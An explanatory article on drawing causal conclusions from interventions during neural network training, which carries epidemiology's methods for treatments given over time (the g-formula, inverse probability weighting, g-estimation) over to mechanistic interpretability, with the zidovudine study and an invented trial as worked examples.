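# Drawing causal conclusions from interventions during neural network training

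## Two causal questions about a trained network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal computation of trained networks. They look for mechanisms, which are identifiable parts or properties of that computation that help produce some behaviour. For example, many language models (networks that predict text) contain a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came after it. Given the sequence A B C A B, this mechanism raises the probability that C comes next.

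Two causal questions arise about a mechanism like this. The first is whether the trained network uses it to continue a repeated phrase, and the second is whether the network needed it to learn to do so. A network may have needed the mechanism during training but no longer use it, just as a stone arch needs a timber frame only while it is being built. Or the network may use the mechanism even though it could have learned to continue repeated phrases without it.

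*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) separates asking why a model gave a certain output on a certain input from asking why the model developed that behaviour at all. Most research on network internals addresses the first question. Biderman and colleagues find the same split in data attribution, where researchers trace a behaviour back to the training examples responsible for it. Some researchers consider what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model trained again. Others take the one training run that happened and work out how each example affected that model. Biderman and colleagues criticise researchers for often conflating the two.

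### How training works

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. When someone feeds in a text, the network combines it with the weights in a long series of arithmetic steps, and the intermediate results are called activations. The activations change from one text to the next, while the weights stay the same.

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit a batch of examples. For a language model it is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program works out the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

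θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is all the weights after step t, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. Real training programs refine this rule and repeat it many thousands of times.

Engineers often add a second term, called a regulariser, to the loss L, so that training minimises L + λR. R measures some property of the network, such as the overall size of its weights, and λ sets how strongly training penalises that property, or rewards it if λ is negative. If R measures how strongly a particular mechanism is present, engineers can use the regulariser to suppress or promote that mechanism while the network learns.

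Most current language models are transformers, a design built largely out of attention heads. A head moves information between positions in a text. For each position it scores the other positions it can see, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds a mixture of information from those positions, in those proportions, to a running record that later components read. The copying mechanism above consists of heads working together. (The proportions go by the confusing name of attention weights. They are activations: the network computes them afresh for every text.)

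Training starts from random weights. A seed is the number that initializes the random-number generator, and it usually fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. A run is one complete training of one network from one seed, and a checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at some step during the run.

Each step depends on the last because the program computes the gradient at the weights the previous step produced. A change at step 1,000 therefore alters what step 1,001 does, and the difference can carry through to the end. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that restarted training several times from a single checkpoint with different random noise. Restarts from early checkpoints could settle into quite different solutions, while restarts from late ones tended to reach similar ones.

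### Removing a mechanism after training or during it

Post-hoc ablation removes or overwrites a mechanism in a trained network without updating the weights afterwards. The experimenter runs the network on the same texts with and without the mechanism and compares the results. *Zero ablation* sets the component's output to zero, and *mean ablation* replaces the output with its average over the training data. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that zeroing often gives noisy results because it can cause disruptions that never occur in the network's normal operation.

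A training-time intervention suppresses, promotes or fixes a mechanism while the network is still learning, so the rest of the network can adapt as training continues.

Two teams can both report that they "ablated" a component and have measured quite different things, because the word refers to two kinds of experiment. In machine learning generally, an ablation study usually means leaving a component out of the design and training the reduced network from scratch. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) notes that researchers typically do their ablations before training and only rarely afterwards. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers usually ablate components after the network has been trained.

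### Causes as comparisons

Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, define a cause practically, as something that changes an outcome when somebody perturbs it. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and the treatment's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so researchers instead compare averages over groups that are alike apart from the treatment.

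In their running example, surveys repeatedly find that people with healthy gums own more bookshelves, but buying bookshelves does not make gums healthier. Wealth and education lead people both to own books and to visit the dentist, so social position is a *confounder*, a common cause of the two things being compared. Social position affects the gums partly through knowledge of how to clean one's teeth. That knowledge is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. A *collider* is a variable with two or more causes. Gum disease is a collider because it can come from poor cleaning or from a faulty immune response. A patient who cleans well and still has gum disease probably has the faulty response, so the two causes are negatively correlated among patients even if they are unrelated in the population. A causal diagram shows these relationships as variables joined by arrows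 from cause to effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable.

All three have counterparts in networks. A random seed might produce both a strong copying mechanism and good performance, which would make the seed a confounder. If a regulariser changes behaviour by weakening an attention pattern, that pattern is a mediator. A researcher who examines only successful runs has selected on a collider, so a network in that sample that lacks the mechanism probably had some other advantage.

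An experimenter can run a trained network on the same text twice, once with the mechanism and once without, and see both potential outcomes. This isn't possible with a patient. Answering the question about learning requires repeating the training run, which takes much more compute.

### Necessary and sufficient

Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing the component eliminates the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers usually test necessity with ablation and often test sufficiency with activation patching. In activation patching, they give the network an input that lacks the relevant information, copy in the component's activations from a run on an input that has it, and check whether the behaviour appears. The rest of the network is still active during this test, so a component can pass it without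 meeting the definition of sufficiency.

When a network has redundant components, one can be sufficient to flip a decision without being necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses an idealised network in which several components each carry enough information to flip a decision. Each is sufficient because patching it in flips the decision, but none is necessary because removing any one shifts the decision only half as far as a flip requires.

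In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) object to inferring from "patching these components changes the behaviour" that "these components are *the* mechanism", since other pathways might produce the behaviour equally well. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method supported. For a claim that a component is necessary, they want a counterfactual showing that the output for a particular input would have been different without it, and a statement of what else stays fixed. In a frozen network the counterfactual is easy enough to check, but specifying what stays fixed takes more thought, because the answer can depend on what the experimenter puts in the component's place.

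According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), even a careful ablation suggests necessity only for the range of inputs tested, and it can push the activations into states that the network does not normally enter.

### Needed at test time, needed for learning

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) argues that methods applied to a finished network cannot show whether a component was necessary during learning. Observing the network without intervening is the weakest of these methods, because a structure may be a by-product of training that does nothing. Biologists call traits that arise as by-products spandrels, and the human chin may be one.

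Ablation is stronger evidence, but Chen and colleagues point out that it can also mislead. A component may be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage, even if the network gains nothing from having it. They suggest that this could happen when a trait develops early in training and later becomes vestigial, like the human tailbone, but other parts of the network have by then grown around it, generating and cancelling information. For example, suppose a head adds a signal s that no longer serves any purpose, and a later component has learned to subtract s. Together they contribute nothing, but if an experimenter removes only the head, the later component still subtracts s, so the network is off by −s and performance falls. The experimenter then concludes that the head was essential. On this argument, the experiment establishes only that the trait emerged and that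 the network cannot recover from losing it.

It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and conclude from a harmless ablation that the mechanism never mattered. The mechanism may have been needed only earlier in training, or later parts of the network may compensate for its loss without further training (self-repair).

Some notation makes the gap exact. Write Y(m, w) for the final score on the behaviour, where m is 1 if the mechanism is present at the end and 0 if it is absent, and w is the rest of the network. Let W₁ be the rest as it develops in ordinary training, and W₀ the rest as it develops while an experimenter suppresses the mechanism throughout. Then:

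Y(1, W₁) − Y(0, W₀) = [Y(1, W₁) − Y(0, W₁)] + [Y(0, W₁) − Y(0, W₀)]

The left side is the effect of suppressing the mechanism throughout training. Post-hoc ablation measures the first bracket. The second bracket compares two networks that both lack the mechanism at the end, but in only one of them did the rest of the network develop alongside it. Experiments on the finished network cannot measure the second bracket, because W₀ has to be trained separately.

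Suppose a network scores 90% normally, 40% after ablation, and 85% when an experimenter suppresses the mechanism from the start of training. The first bracket (normal minus ablated) is 50 points, and the second (ablated minus suppressed) is −45. This suggests that the mechanism is *replaceable*: the finished network uses it, but learning would have found another route without it (compensation). If the scores were instead 90%, 88% and 40%, the brackets would be 2 and 48 points. That pattern would indicate a *temporarily needed* mechanism, which learning needs for a time but the finished network can do without.

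These readings are not conclusive. The vestigial head in Chen and colleagues' argument would also produce the first set of scores. Training-time interventions also have their own problem when the experimenter adjusts them to the state of the network, because earlier treatment then affects the variables that guide later treatment (treatment-confounder feedback).

In *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, Keskin (2026) trained networks of simulated nerve cells on a two-way classification task. Each network had a main population of 2,000 cells, with or without a side pathway of 40 cells. With the pathway, 49 of 50 runs learned the task, compared with 35 of 50 without it. When Keskin removed the pathway from 20 networks that had already learned the task, 16 showed no change, though one fell from 98.9% accuracy to 62.0%. Judging by these figures, the pathway matters more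 for learning the task than for performing it.

Keskin also cut the pathway partway through training. Two of 13 networks failed when the cut came after 5 passes through the data, one of 12 after 10 passes, and one of 12 after 25. Keskin attributes these failures to the other cells having come to depend on the pathway, but four failures are weak evidence for that. And in the same experiment, none of the 13 networks that lacked the pathway from the start failed. If the true failure rate were the 30% seen in the main experiment, that would happen only about 1% of the time.

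### One network or any network

Keskin's 35 successes also show that the pathway was not necessary for learning, though it made learning more reliable. Someone who had trained only one network without it could have concluded that the pathway was necessary or that it was not, depending on the seed.

A claim that something is necessary in one network is about a single set of weights, while a claim that it is necessary for any network trained the same way is about the training procedure and has to hold across seeds. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 30 small networks the same training to report whether a string of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but they differed in the smallest number of units that carried the answer. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. A set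 of units counted as carrying the answer if copying its activations from another input changed the output to match the answer for that input more than 90% of the time.

The result for language models is milder. Five models that differed only in their seed all needed two attention heads for a task about who received what in a sentence. Some needed three, but only under a stricter threshold of 95%. In one language model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, so claims about a network should often be limited to a particular checkpoint. These numbers are the sizes of sufficient sets and don't show which units are necessary. Still, if one network performs a task with two units and another that differs only in its seed uses four, a finding that a particular unit is necessary in the first may have no counterpart in the second.

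Biderman and colleagues note that researchers who study a phenomenon across many seeds implicitly treat the details specific to one seed as noise to average away, and that those who study a single network cannot tell which details those are. Often they have little choice, because most models are released without alternative seeds or intermediate checkpoints. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges the problem and points to Pythia and OLMo 2, two openly released families of language models, as models that already make such work possible.

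## How epidemiology handles treatments given over time

Doctors who treat a patient for years change the treatment as the patient's condition changes, much as an experimenter might adjust an intervention to the state of a partly trained network. Since the 1980s, epidemiologists have studied the difficulties this causes. One of their best-known examples is zidovudine (AZT), the first approved HIV drug.

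HIV destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that help coordinate the immune response. Doctors count these cells to judge how far an infection has advanced, and a low count was a reason to prescribe zidovudine. The men who took the drug were therefore sicker than those who did not.

Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, analysed the records of 2,178 HIV-positive men in the United States. The men had agreed to be examined every six months, and none had AIDS or took antiretroviral drugs at the start. By the end, 1,296 had begun zidovudine and 750 had died. Men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of men off it, which on its face suggests that zidovudine increased the risk of death.

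Adjusting for each man's condition at the start, including his age, blood counts and symptoms, brought the ratio down to 2.3, so the drug still looked harmful. But a man's CD4 count might have been healthy at the start and fallen two years later, leading him to begin zidovudine, and adjusting for his starting condition would not account for this.

Hernán and colleagues also adjusted for the CD4 count and the other measurements month by month and got a ratio of 0.4, which would imply a large benefit from zidovudine. They say this figure has no causal interpretation, because earlier zidovudine affects the measurements. The CD4 count influences who gets the drug, and the drug influences later CD4 counts. Ordinary adjustment cannot handle this loop, which is called treatment-confounder feedback. A method designed for it gave a ratio of 0.7, so zidovudine appears to have lowered the death rate.

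| Analysis | Mortality ratio, on the drug versus off it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Adjusted for condition at the start | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Adjusted for condition at the start and in each month | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Marginal structural model | 0.7 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

(The last interval ends at 0.96 before rounding, so the study only just rules out a drug with no effect.)

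James Robins described the general problem in 1986, in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, using the example of workers exposed to a workplace hazard. People with disabilities tend to leave their jobs. Leaving ends the exposure and also predicts an earlier death, so the workers with the longest exposure are often those who stayed healthy enough to keep working. If the hazard also makes people leave, there is feedback, because earlier exposure affects later exposure.

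### Comparing schedules

If patients take a drug once, its average effect is the mean outcome if everyone took it minus the mean outcome if nobody did. If they can take it every month, its effect is defined only once we specify two treatment schedules to compare. A schedule, which Hernán and Robins (2020) call a strategy in *Causal Inference*, is a rule that determines the treatment at every time.

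Aₖ is the treatment at time k (1 if the patient gets it, 0 if not), Lₖ is the patient's measured condition just before that treatment, and Y is the final outcome. A bar means a whole history, so Ā is the full sequence of treatments. Y(ā) is the outcome a patient would have under the sequence ā, and the average effect of ā compared with another sequence ā′ is E[Y(ā)] − E[Y(ā′)], where E means the average over the population.

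A static schedule, such as "treat every month" or "treat every other month", fixes the sequence of treatments in advance. Sixty monthly decisions about whether to treat allow 2⁶⁰ static schedules, and each pair of schedules defines a different effect.

A dynamic schedule depends on how the patient is doing, for example "once the CD4 count is low, treat every month from then on". Two patients can follow this schedule perfectly and get quite different amounts of the drug. Most medical treatment is dynamic, if only because doctors have to stop a drug that turns out to be toxic.

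### Exchangeability, positivity and consistency

The cleanest way to compare treatment schedules is to randomise treatment again at each time point. The experimenter may let the probability of treatment depend on the patient's history, such as by treating 80% of patients with a low CD4 count and 40% of those with a high one. Hernán and Robins call this a sequentially randomised experiment. Few people run one, but it shows what an analyst of ordinary medical records has to assume.

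*Exchangeability* means that, among patients with the same treatment history and the same measured condition, those who get the next treatment are comparable to those who do not. More exactly, their potential outcomes do not depend on which group they are in:

Y(ā) is independent of Aₖ, given Āₖ₋₁ = āₖ₋₁ and L̄ₖ, at every time k

Randomisation guarantees this condition. In medical records, the condition fails if doctors base treatment on a sign of illness that nobody recorded, and no test on the records can show whether they did. Hernán and colleagues had to assume that their measurements captured every such sign, and they admitted that in practice this "would never be precisely or sometimes even approximately true".

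*Positivity* means that every treatment in the comparison has some chance of occurring in every state that patients reach:

Pr(Aₖ = aₖ | Āₖ₋₁ = āₖ₋₁, L̄ₖ = l̄ₖ) > 0

If doctors always prescribe the drug below a certain CD4 count, there are no untreated patients below it to learn from.

*Consistency* means that a patient who received the sequence ā has the outcome Y(ā). This requires a well-defined treatment. If "treated" covers a large dose at one clinic and a tiny one at another, Y(1) does not refer to a single outcome.

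The same data can be good enough to compare some treatment schedules but not others. Suppose some patients had an unrecorded clinic visit at time 0 that affected both whether they got the drug and their next CD4 reading. Hernán and Robins show that, as long as the reading itself has no effect on health, the records can still be used to compare static schedules, but not to evaluate a dynamic schedule that uses the reading. To predict the result of "treat if the reading is low", an analyst needs to know how often the reading would be low, and the unrecorded visit distorts that estimate.

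### A trial of a drug that does nothing

Meeting all three conditions is not enough if the analyst adjusts in the ordinary way. Hernán and Robins demonstrate this with an invented trial of 32,000 people with HIV. At time 0, a coin flip decides whether each person gets the drug. At time 1, the experimenters measure everyone's CD4 count and randomise again, giving the drug to 40% of people with a high count and 80% of people with a low one. Later they score everyone's health, with higher scores for better health.

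In this invented example, the drug raises the CD4 count but has no effect on anyone's health score. Hidden immune damage lowers both the count and the score.

| Drug at time 0 | CD4 count at time 1 | Drug at time 1 | People | Mean health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | High | No | 2,400 | 84 |
| No | High | Yes | 1,600 | 84 |
| No | Low | No | 2,400 | 52 |
| No | Low | Yes | 9,600 | 52 |
| Yes | High | No | 4,800 | 76 |
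| Yes | High | Yes | 3,200 | 76 |
| Yes | Low | No | 1,600 | 44 |
| Yes | Low | Yes | 6,400 | 44 |

Taken one at a time, both doses come out as useless, as they should. People with the same first treatment and the same CD4 count have the same mean score whether or not they got the second dose. For the first dose, the 16,000 people who went without it average (4,000 × 84 + 12,000 × 52) / 16,000 = 60, and the 16,000 who got it average (8,000 × 76 + 8,000 × 44) / 16,000 = 60. (Anyone checking this against the book's April 2024 revision should know that a margin note there misprints one 2,400 as 2,600.)

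Now compare "always treat" with "never treat". The simplest analysis takes the people who happened to get the drug both times and the people who never got it:

- always: (3,200 × 76 + 6,400 × 44) / 9,600 = 54.7
- never: (2,400 × 84 + 2,400 × 52) / 4,800 = 68.0

The difference is −13.3, so a useless drug looks harmful. This is ordinary confounding, because the experimenters gave the second dose more often to people with low counts, who were sicker.

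The textbook remedy is to stratify, which means comparing people who have the same CD4 count. Among people with a high count, those who always got the drug average 76 and those who never did average 84. Among people with a low count, the averages are 44 and 52. The difference is −8 in both groups, so any weighted average of the two is also −8, while the correct answer is zero.

It helps to imagine who these people could be. One population that would give exactly these figures has three kinds of people:

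- Half have such damaged immune systems that their count is low with or without the drug. They average 44.
- A quarter have a high count either way. They average 84.
- A quarter have a low count without the drug and a high count with it. They average 68.

Treatment doesn't affect anyone's score. Among people with a high count at time 1, those who missed the first dose all come from the healthiest group and average 84, while those who took it are an even mixture of the healthiest group and people whose count the drug had raised, and average 76. Among people with a low count, those who took the first dose all come from the most damaged group and average 44, while those who missed it also include people whose count the drug would have raised, and average 52. Stratifying by count therefore makes the people who took the first dose differ in health from those who missed it within each stratum.

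In a causal diagram the CD4 count is a collider, because both the first dose and the hidden damage affect it:

first dose → CD4 count ← hidden damage → health score

This path creates no association between the first dose and the health score if the analyst doesn't adjust for the count. Comparing people with the same count opens the path and creates an association, even though the first dose has no effect on the health score.

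Adjusting for the count can also hide a real effect. Consider a version of the example with no hidden damage, in which a person scores 80 with a high count and 50 with a low one. As before, the first dose raises the share of people with a high count from 25% to 50%, so it raises the average score from 57.5 to 65. Among people with the same count, however, the dose makes no difference, because its whole benefit comes through the count. The CD4 count is then a mediator of the first dose's effect and a confounder of the second's, so stratifying by it to deal with the confounding also removes the first dose's benefit from the estimate.

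Regression and matching fail in the same way as stratification because they also compare people with the same count. Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

The collider in the invented trial makes the drug look worse than it is, but a collider can also make a drug look better. Hernán and colleagues give the example of red blood cells, which the body makes in the bone marrow. Zidovudine can damage the marrow. A man with a normal red-cell count after months on the drug therefore probably had healthier marrow to begin with than an untreated man with the same count. Comparing men with equal counts would make past zidovudine look protective even if it did nothing for survival. Hernán and colleagues' ratio of 0.4 came from a regression that included such measurements and left out past treatment, so it estimates neither the drug's overall effect nor its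 direct effect.

### The g-formula

Robins's solution was to stop comparing people within each CD4 group, and to work out instead what the whole population would look like under each schedule. For two treatment times the g-formula is:

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = Σₗ E[Y | A₀ = a₀, L₁ = l, A₁ = a₁] × Pr(L₁ = l | A₀ = a₀)

For "never treat", start with the 16,000 people who went without the first dose. At time 1, 4,000 of them had a high count and 12,000 a low one, which gives proportions of 0.25 and 0.75. Next, find the mean scores of the people who then also went without the second dose. These are 84 for a high count and 52 for a low one. Finally, average the scores in those proportions:

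84 × 0.25 + 52 × 0.75 = 21 + 39 = 60

For "always treat", the people who got the first dose split evenly between high and low counts, and those who then got the second dose average 76 and 44:

76 × 0.5 + 44 × 0.5 = 38 + 22 = 60

The difference is zero, which is correct.

Stratification used the same four means and got −8. The g-formula succeeds because it recombines the CD4 groups, in the proportions each schedule would produce, before comparing the schedules. Both sides of the comparison then include all three kinds of people in equal numbers. Any benefit that comes through the CD4 count is also counted, because the proportions reflect the schedule's effect on the count. In the altered example, the formula gives the correct values, 57.5 and 65.

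With more treatment times the formula has one factor for each time:

E[Y(ā)] = Σ E[Y | Ā = ā, L̄ = l̄] × ∏ₖ Pr(Lₖ = lₖ | Āₖ₋₁ = āₖ₋₁, L̄ₖ₋₁ = l̄ₖ₋₁)

The sum runs over every possible history l̄ of the patient's condition and amounts to a simulation. The analyst starts with the patients' initial conditions, imposes the schedule's first treatment, draws each patient's next condition from what happened to similar patients who got that treatment, then imposes the second treatment and continues to the end of the schedule.

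The formula gives a number whether or not the conditions hold. If the analyst had never recorded the CD4 count, there would be nothing to sum over, and the formula would reduce to the raw averages of 54.7 and 68.

Real studies have too many possible histories to tabulate, so analysts estimate each factor in the formula with a regression model. This leads to what Hernán and Robins call the g-null paradox. When a drug has no effect and there is feedback, the usual regression models generally cannot all be correct, so analysts with a large enough study could reject a true hypothesis of no effect. Hernán and Robins think the resulting bias is usually small compared with random variation, since analysts who use the formula still report null results.

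### Inverse probability weighting

The same zero comes out of a method that never models the patient's condition. The analyst counts some people more than once, until the CD4 count no longer predicts who gets the drug. Each person's weight is one divided by the probability of the treatments that person actually received:

W = ∏ₖ 1 / Pr(Aₖ | Āₖ₋₁, L̄ₖ)

In the invented trial, the experimenters set these probabilities themselves. Someone with a low count who never got the drug had a 0.5 chance of missing the first dose and a 0.2 chance of missing the second. The chance of missing both was 0.1, so this person counts ten times.

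| Treatment received | CD4 count | People | Probability | Weight | People after weighting | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | High | 2,400 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 3.33 | 8,000 | 84 |
| Never | Low | 2,400 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 10 | 24,000 | 52 |
| Always | High | 3,200 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 5 | 16,000 | 76 |
| Always | Low | 6,400 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 2.5 | 16,000 | 44 |

After weighting, each schedule has 32,000 people, the same number as the original trial, and the plain average is 60 for both. The weights give the same proportions as the g-formula, 25% and 75% for "never" and 50% each for "always".

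In the zidovudine study, nobody had set the probabilities of treatment, so Hernán and colleagues estimated them. They split the records into 143,194 person-months and modelled each man's chance of starting the drug in a given month from his latest blood counts and symptoms. They also modelled and weighted for his chance of still being in the study, because men who drop out may differ from men who stay.

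Some treatment histories turned out to be very unlikely. At 24 months the smallest estimated probability was 0.002, so one man would have counted as 500. Positivity held, but only just, and a few such men can dominate an estimate. The usual remedy is to stabilise the weights by putting a second probability on top:

SW = ∏ₖ Pr(Aₖ | Āₖ₋₁) / Pr(Aₖ | Āₖ₋₁, L̄ₖ)

The numerator of a stabilised weight ignores the patient's changing condition, so the weight is far from 1 only when that condition substantially affected the treatment. Hernán and colleagues also included each man's starting condition in the numerator, then adjusted for it in the final model. Their stabilised treatment weights at 24 months ranged from 0.14 to 6.67. Stabilised and unstabilised weights gave similar estimates of the mortality ratio (0.76 and 0.74), but the unstabilised confidence interval was about 30% wider and included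 1. Stabilised weights in this form do not work for dynamic schedules.

### Marginal structural models and structural nested models

Two treatment times allow only four static schedules, and a trial of 32,000 people can estimate the average outcome of each one separately. With sixty treatment times, hardly any two patients have the same history, so the analyst needs some assumption that links the schedules.

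A *marginal structural model* makes that assumption about the average potential outcome. For example, it might say that only the total number of doses matters:

E[Y(ā)] = β₀ + β₁ × (number of doses in ā)

This replaces 2⁶⁰ unknown averages with two unknown numbers. The model is structural because it describes potential outcomes, and marginal because it averages over the patient's changing condition instead of holding it fixed. The analyst estimates it by fitting an ordinary regression to the weighted population. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000) presented the approach to epidemiologists in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, a companion to the zidovudine paper.

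The zidovudine model works the same way but describes the death rate. If a(t) is 1 when a man is on the drug at time t, and V is his condition at the start, his death rate is λ₀(t) × exp(β₁a(t) + β₂V). The estimate of β₁ was −0.301, which gives the ratio of exp(−0.301) = 0.74.

A model that counts every dose equally will give misleading estimates if only the last five months of treatment matter. The analyst can test for this by adding recent doses to the regression as a separate term.

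A *structural nested model* describes the effect of one last dose. Take patients with a given history up to time k. Give them a dose at time k and nothing afterwards, and compare that with giving them nothing from time k onwards:

E[Y(āₖ₋₁, aₖ, 0, …, 0) − Y(āₖ₋₁, 0, 0, …, 0) | Āₖ₋₁ = āₖ₋₁, L̄ₖ = l̄ₖ] = aₖ × γₖ(āₖ₋₁, l̄ₖ; β)

The function γₖ gives the size of the last dose's effect, which may depend on the patient's condition at the time of that dose. Each treatment time has one such equation.

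The analyst uses g-estimation to estimate the effects in reverse order, starting with the final dose. The analyst guesses the effect of that dose and subtracts it from the scores of everyone who got it. If the guess is right, the result is the score they would have had without the final dose. By exchangeability, that score cannot differ on average between people who got the dose and people with the same history who did not.

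In the invented trial, among people who missed the first dose and had a high CD4 count, those who did not get the second dose average 84. Those who got it average 84 − ψ after the guessed effect, ψ, is subtracted. The two averages must match, so ψ is 0. (If those who got it had averaged 90 before the subtraction, ψ would have been 6.) The other three histories also give 0. Once the second dose's effect has been estimated, the same comparison for the first dose gives 60 = 60 − ψ₀, so its effect is also 0.

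Marginal structural models are easier to use because they look like ordinary regressions. Structural nested models are better suited to dynamic schedules because they describe how a dose's effect varies with the patient's condition. They also work better when positivity fails. Hernán and colleagues advise against marginal structural models when some condition makes the treatment certain, as in workplace studies. People who have left the job have no chance of further exposure, so weighting can't make up for the lack of exposed people among them. G-estimation of a structural nested model can still use the workers who remain.

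All of these methods agree exactly in the invented trial because it is small enough to tabulate. In real studies they rely on different regression models, and Hernán and Robins recommend using both the g-formula and weighting. A large gap between the answers means that at least one of the models is wrong, although two wrong models can also agree. Doubly robust methods combine a model of treatment with a model of the outcome, and give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. Neither comparing answers nor combining models corrects the bias that can arise when doctors acted on something that nobody recorded.

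### Assignment and adherence

Even a randomised trial has a version of this problem, because people do not always follow their assigned schedule. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the effect of assigning people to a schedule, whether or not they follow it. The *per-protocol effect* is the effect the schedule would have if everyone followed it.

The intention-to-treat effect is easier to estimate. Assignment is random, so the analyst can simply compare the groups, provided that few people drop out of the trial. But this is the effect of being assigned a treatment, which can differ from the effect of taking it. In an example from Hernán and Robins, a trial compares ibuprofen with an expensive painkiller that works equally well. More people stop taking the ibuprofen because of a mild, easily treated side effect. The ibuprofen group ends up in more pain, and the investigators wrongly conclude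 that ibuprofen is the weaker drug. In a safety trial this error can be dangerous, because a harmful drug may look safe if most people stop taking it before it hurts them.

Estimating the per-protocol effect by dropping everyone who strayed from their schedule brings the confounding back, because people who stick to a treatment usually differ from people who give up on it. The trial in effect becomes an observational study of those who followed the schedule. If people's health affects whether they continue and the treatment affects their health, the analyst again needs the g-formula, weighting or g-estimation.

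A study also has to define what following the schedule means. If the protocol tells patients to stop when the drug becomes toxic, a patient who stops for that reason has followed it. In the zidovudine study, Hernán and colleagues assumed that every man who started the drug stayed on it. If many men stopped, the ratio of 0.7 is closer to the effect of starting zidovudine than to the effect of taking it continuously.

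A schedule can also combine two different treatments. Suppose an experimenter randomises a drug A and, a month later, also randomises M, a variable through which the drug might work. The *controlled direct effect* is the effect of the drug while the experimenter holds M at a chosen value m:

E[Y(a = 1, m)] − E[Y(a = 0, m)]

The effect of A may be large when m is 0 and absent when m is 1, so the value of m has to be stated. Hernán and Robins point out that this is a comparison of two schedules, with A as the first treatment and M as the second, and the same three conditions apply to both treatments. Comparing people who happen to have the same value of M is not a substitute for setting M. If a hidden factor affects both M and the outcome, M is a collider, and the comparison is biased, as it was for people with the same CD4 count.

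## A training run as a sequence of treatments

The same reasoning applies to neural networks if we think of each training run as a patient. An experimenter who penalises a mechanism at some steps but not others is giving the run a course of treatment. The network changes in response, as a patient's blood counts do.

| Medical study | Training experiment |
|---|---|
| Patient | One run, from one seed |
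| Treatment in month k | Intervention at step t |
| Patient's condition just before treatment | Network's state just before step t |
| Health at the end of the study | Final behaviour |
| Treatment strategy | Treatment schedule |
| Population of patients | All the seeds that the training program could start from |

No published study seems to apply the g-formula, inverse probability weighting or g-estimation to interventions on a training run, so using them this way is a new application of standard theory. Researchers usually combine the two fields by using neural networks for causal inference. For example, *A plug-in estimator of the non-iterative conditional expectation g-formula* (2026) uses a neural network to compute the g-formula for treatments given over time. The nearest precedent is *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), in which the treatment is training on a particular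 piece of text and the outcome is the model's ability to predict that text. It uses difference-in-differences, an econometric method that compares the change in a treated group with the change over the same period in an untreated group.

An experimenter can save the entire state of a training run, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this state includes not just the weights but also the position in the data order and the running averages of past gradients kept by the optimiser, the part of the training program that updates the weights. Given the full state, the probabilities for the next update do not depend on anything earlier in the run.

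But nobody can adjust for billions of numbers, and the usual summaries leave out information. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) compared thirteen runs of a small language model at points where they matched on measures such as loss, accuracy and training step. Some of the matched networks later developed differently, so two runs with the same loss are not necessarily exchangeable.

Treatment-confounder feedback arises when the intervention responds to the network's state. Suppose a program raises the penalty whenever the mechanism gets stronger. The runs in which the mechanism grows fastest then get the largest penalties, so an analyst who plots final accuracy against total penalty is comparing runs that also differ in how fast the mechanism grows. Separating the penalty's effect from that difference requires g-methods. The experimenter can measure the effect of the whole rule without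 g-methods by training every seed once with the rule and once with no penalty.

### Four different effects

Aₜ is 1 if the experimenter suppresses the mechanism at step t, and 0 if not. A static schedule ā is a string of ones and zeros. Ordinary training is 0̄, and suppression throughout is 1̄. Y(ā) is a run's final score under ā, and E is the average over seeds.

The *total effect* of a schedule is

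E[Y(ā)] − E[Y(0̄)]

This includes everything the network learns in response, such as another route to the same behaviour.

The *effect of a time window* is the total effect of suppressing the mechanism only from step j to step k:

E[Y(0, …, 0, 1, …, 1, 0, …, 0)] − E[Y(0̄)]

By moving the window, an experimenter can look for the period in which learning needs the mechanism.

The *controlled direct effect* of suppression holds some other variable Z at a set value z:

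E[Y(1̄, z)] − E[Y(0̄, z)]

If Z is the strength of a substitute mechanism, setting z = 0 means blocking the substitute in both groups.

The *effect of post-hoc ablation* is the effect of a treatment that comes after the last training step, T:

E[Y(0̄, ablation after T)] − E[Y(0̄)]

The network can no longer learn, but it can still self-repair. The change in behaviour therefore reflects both the component and how the rest of the system responds to the manipulation, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes.

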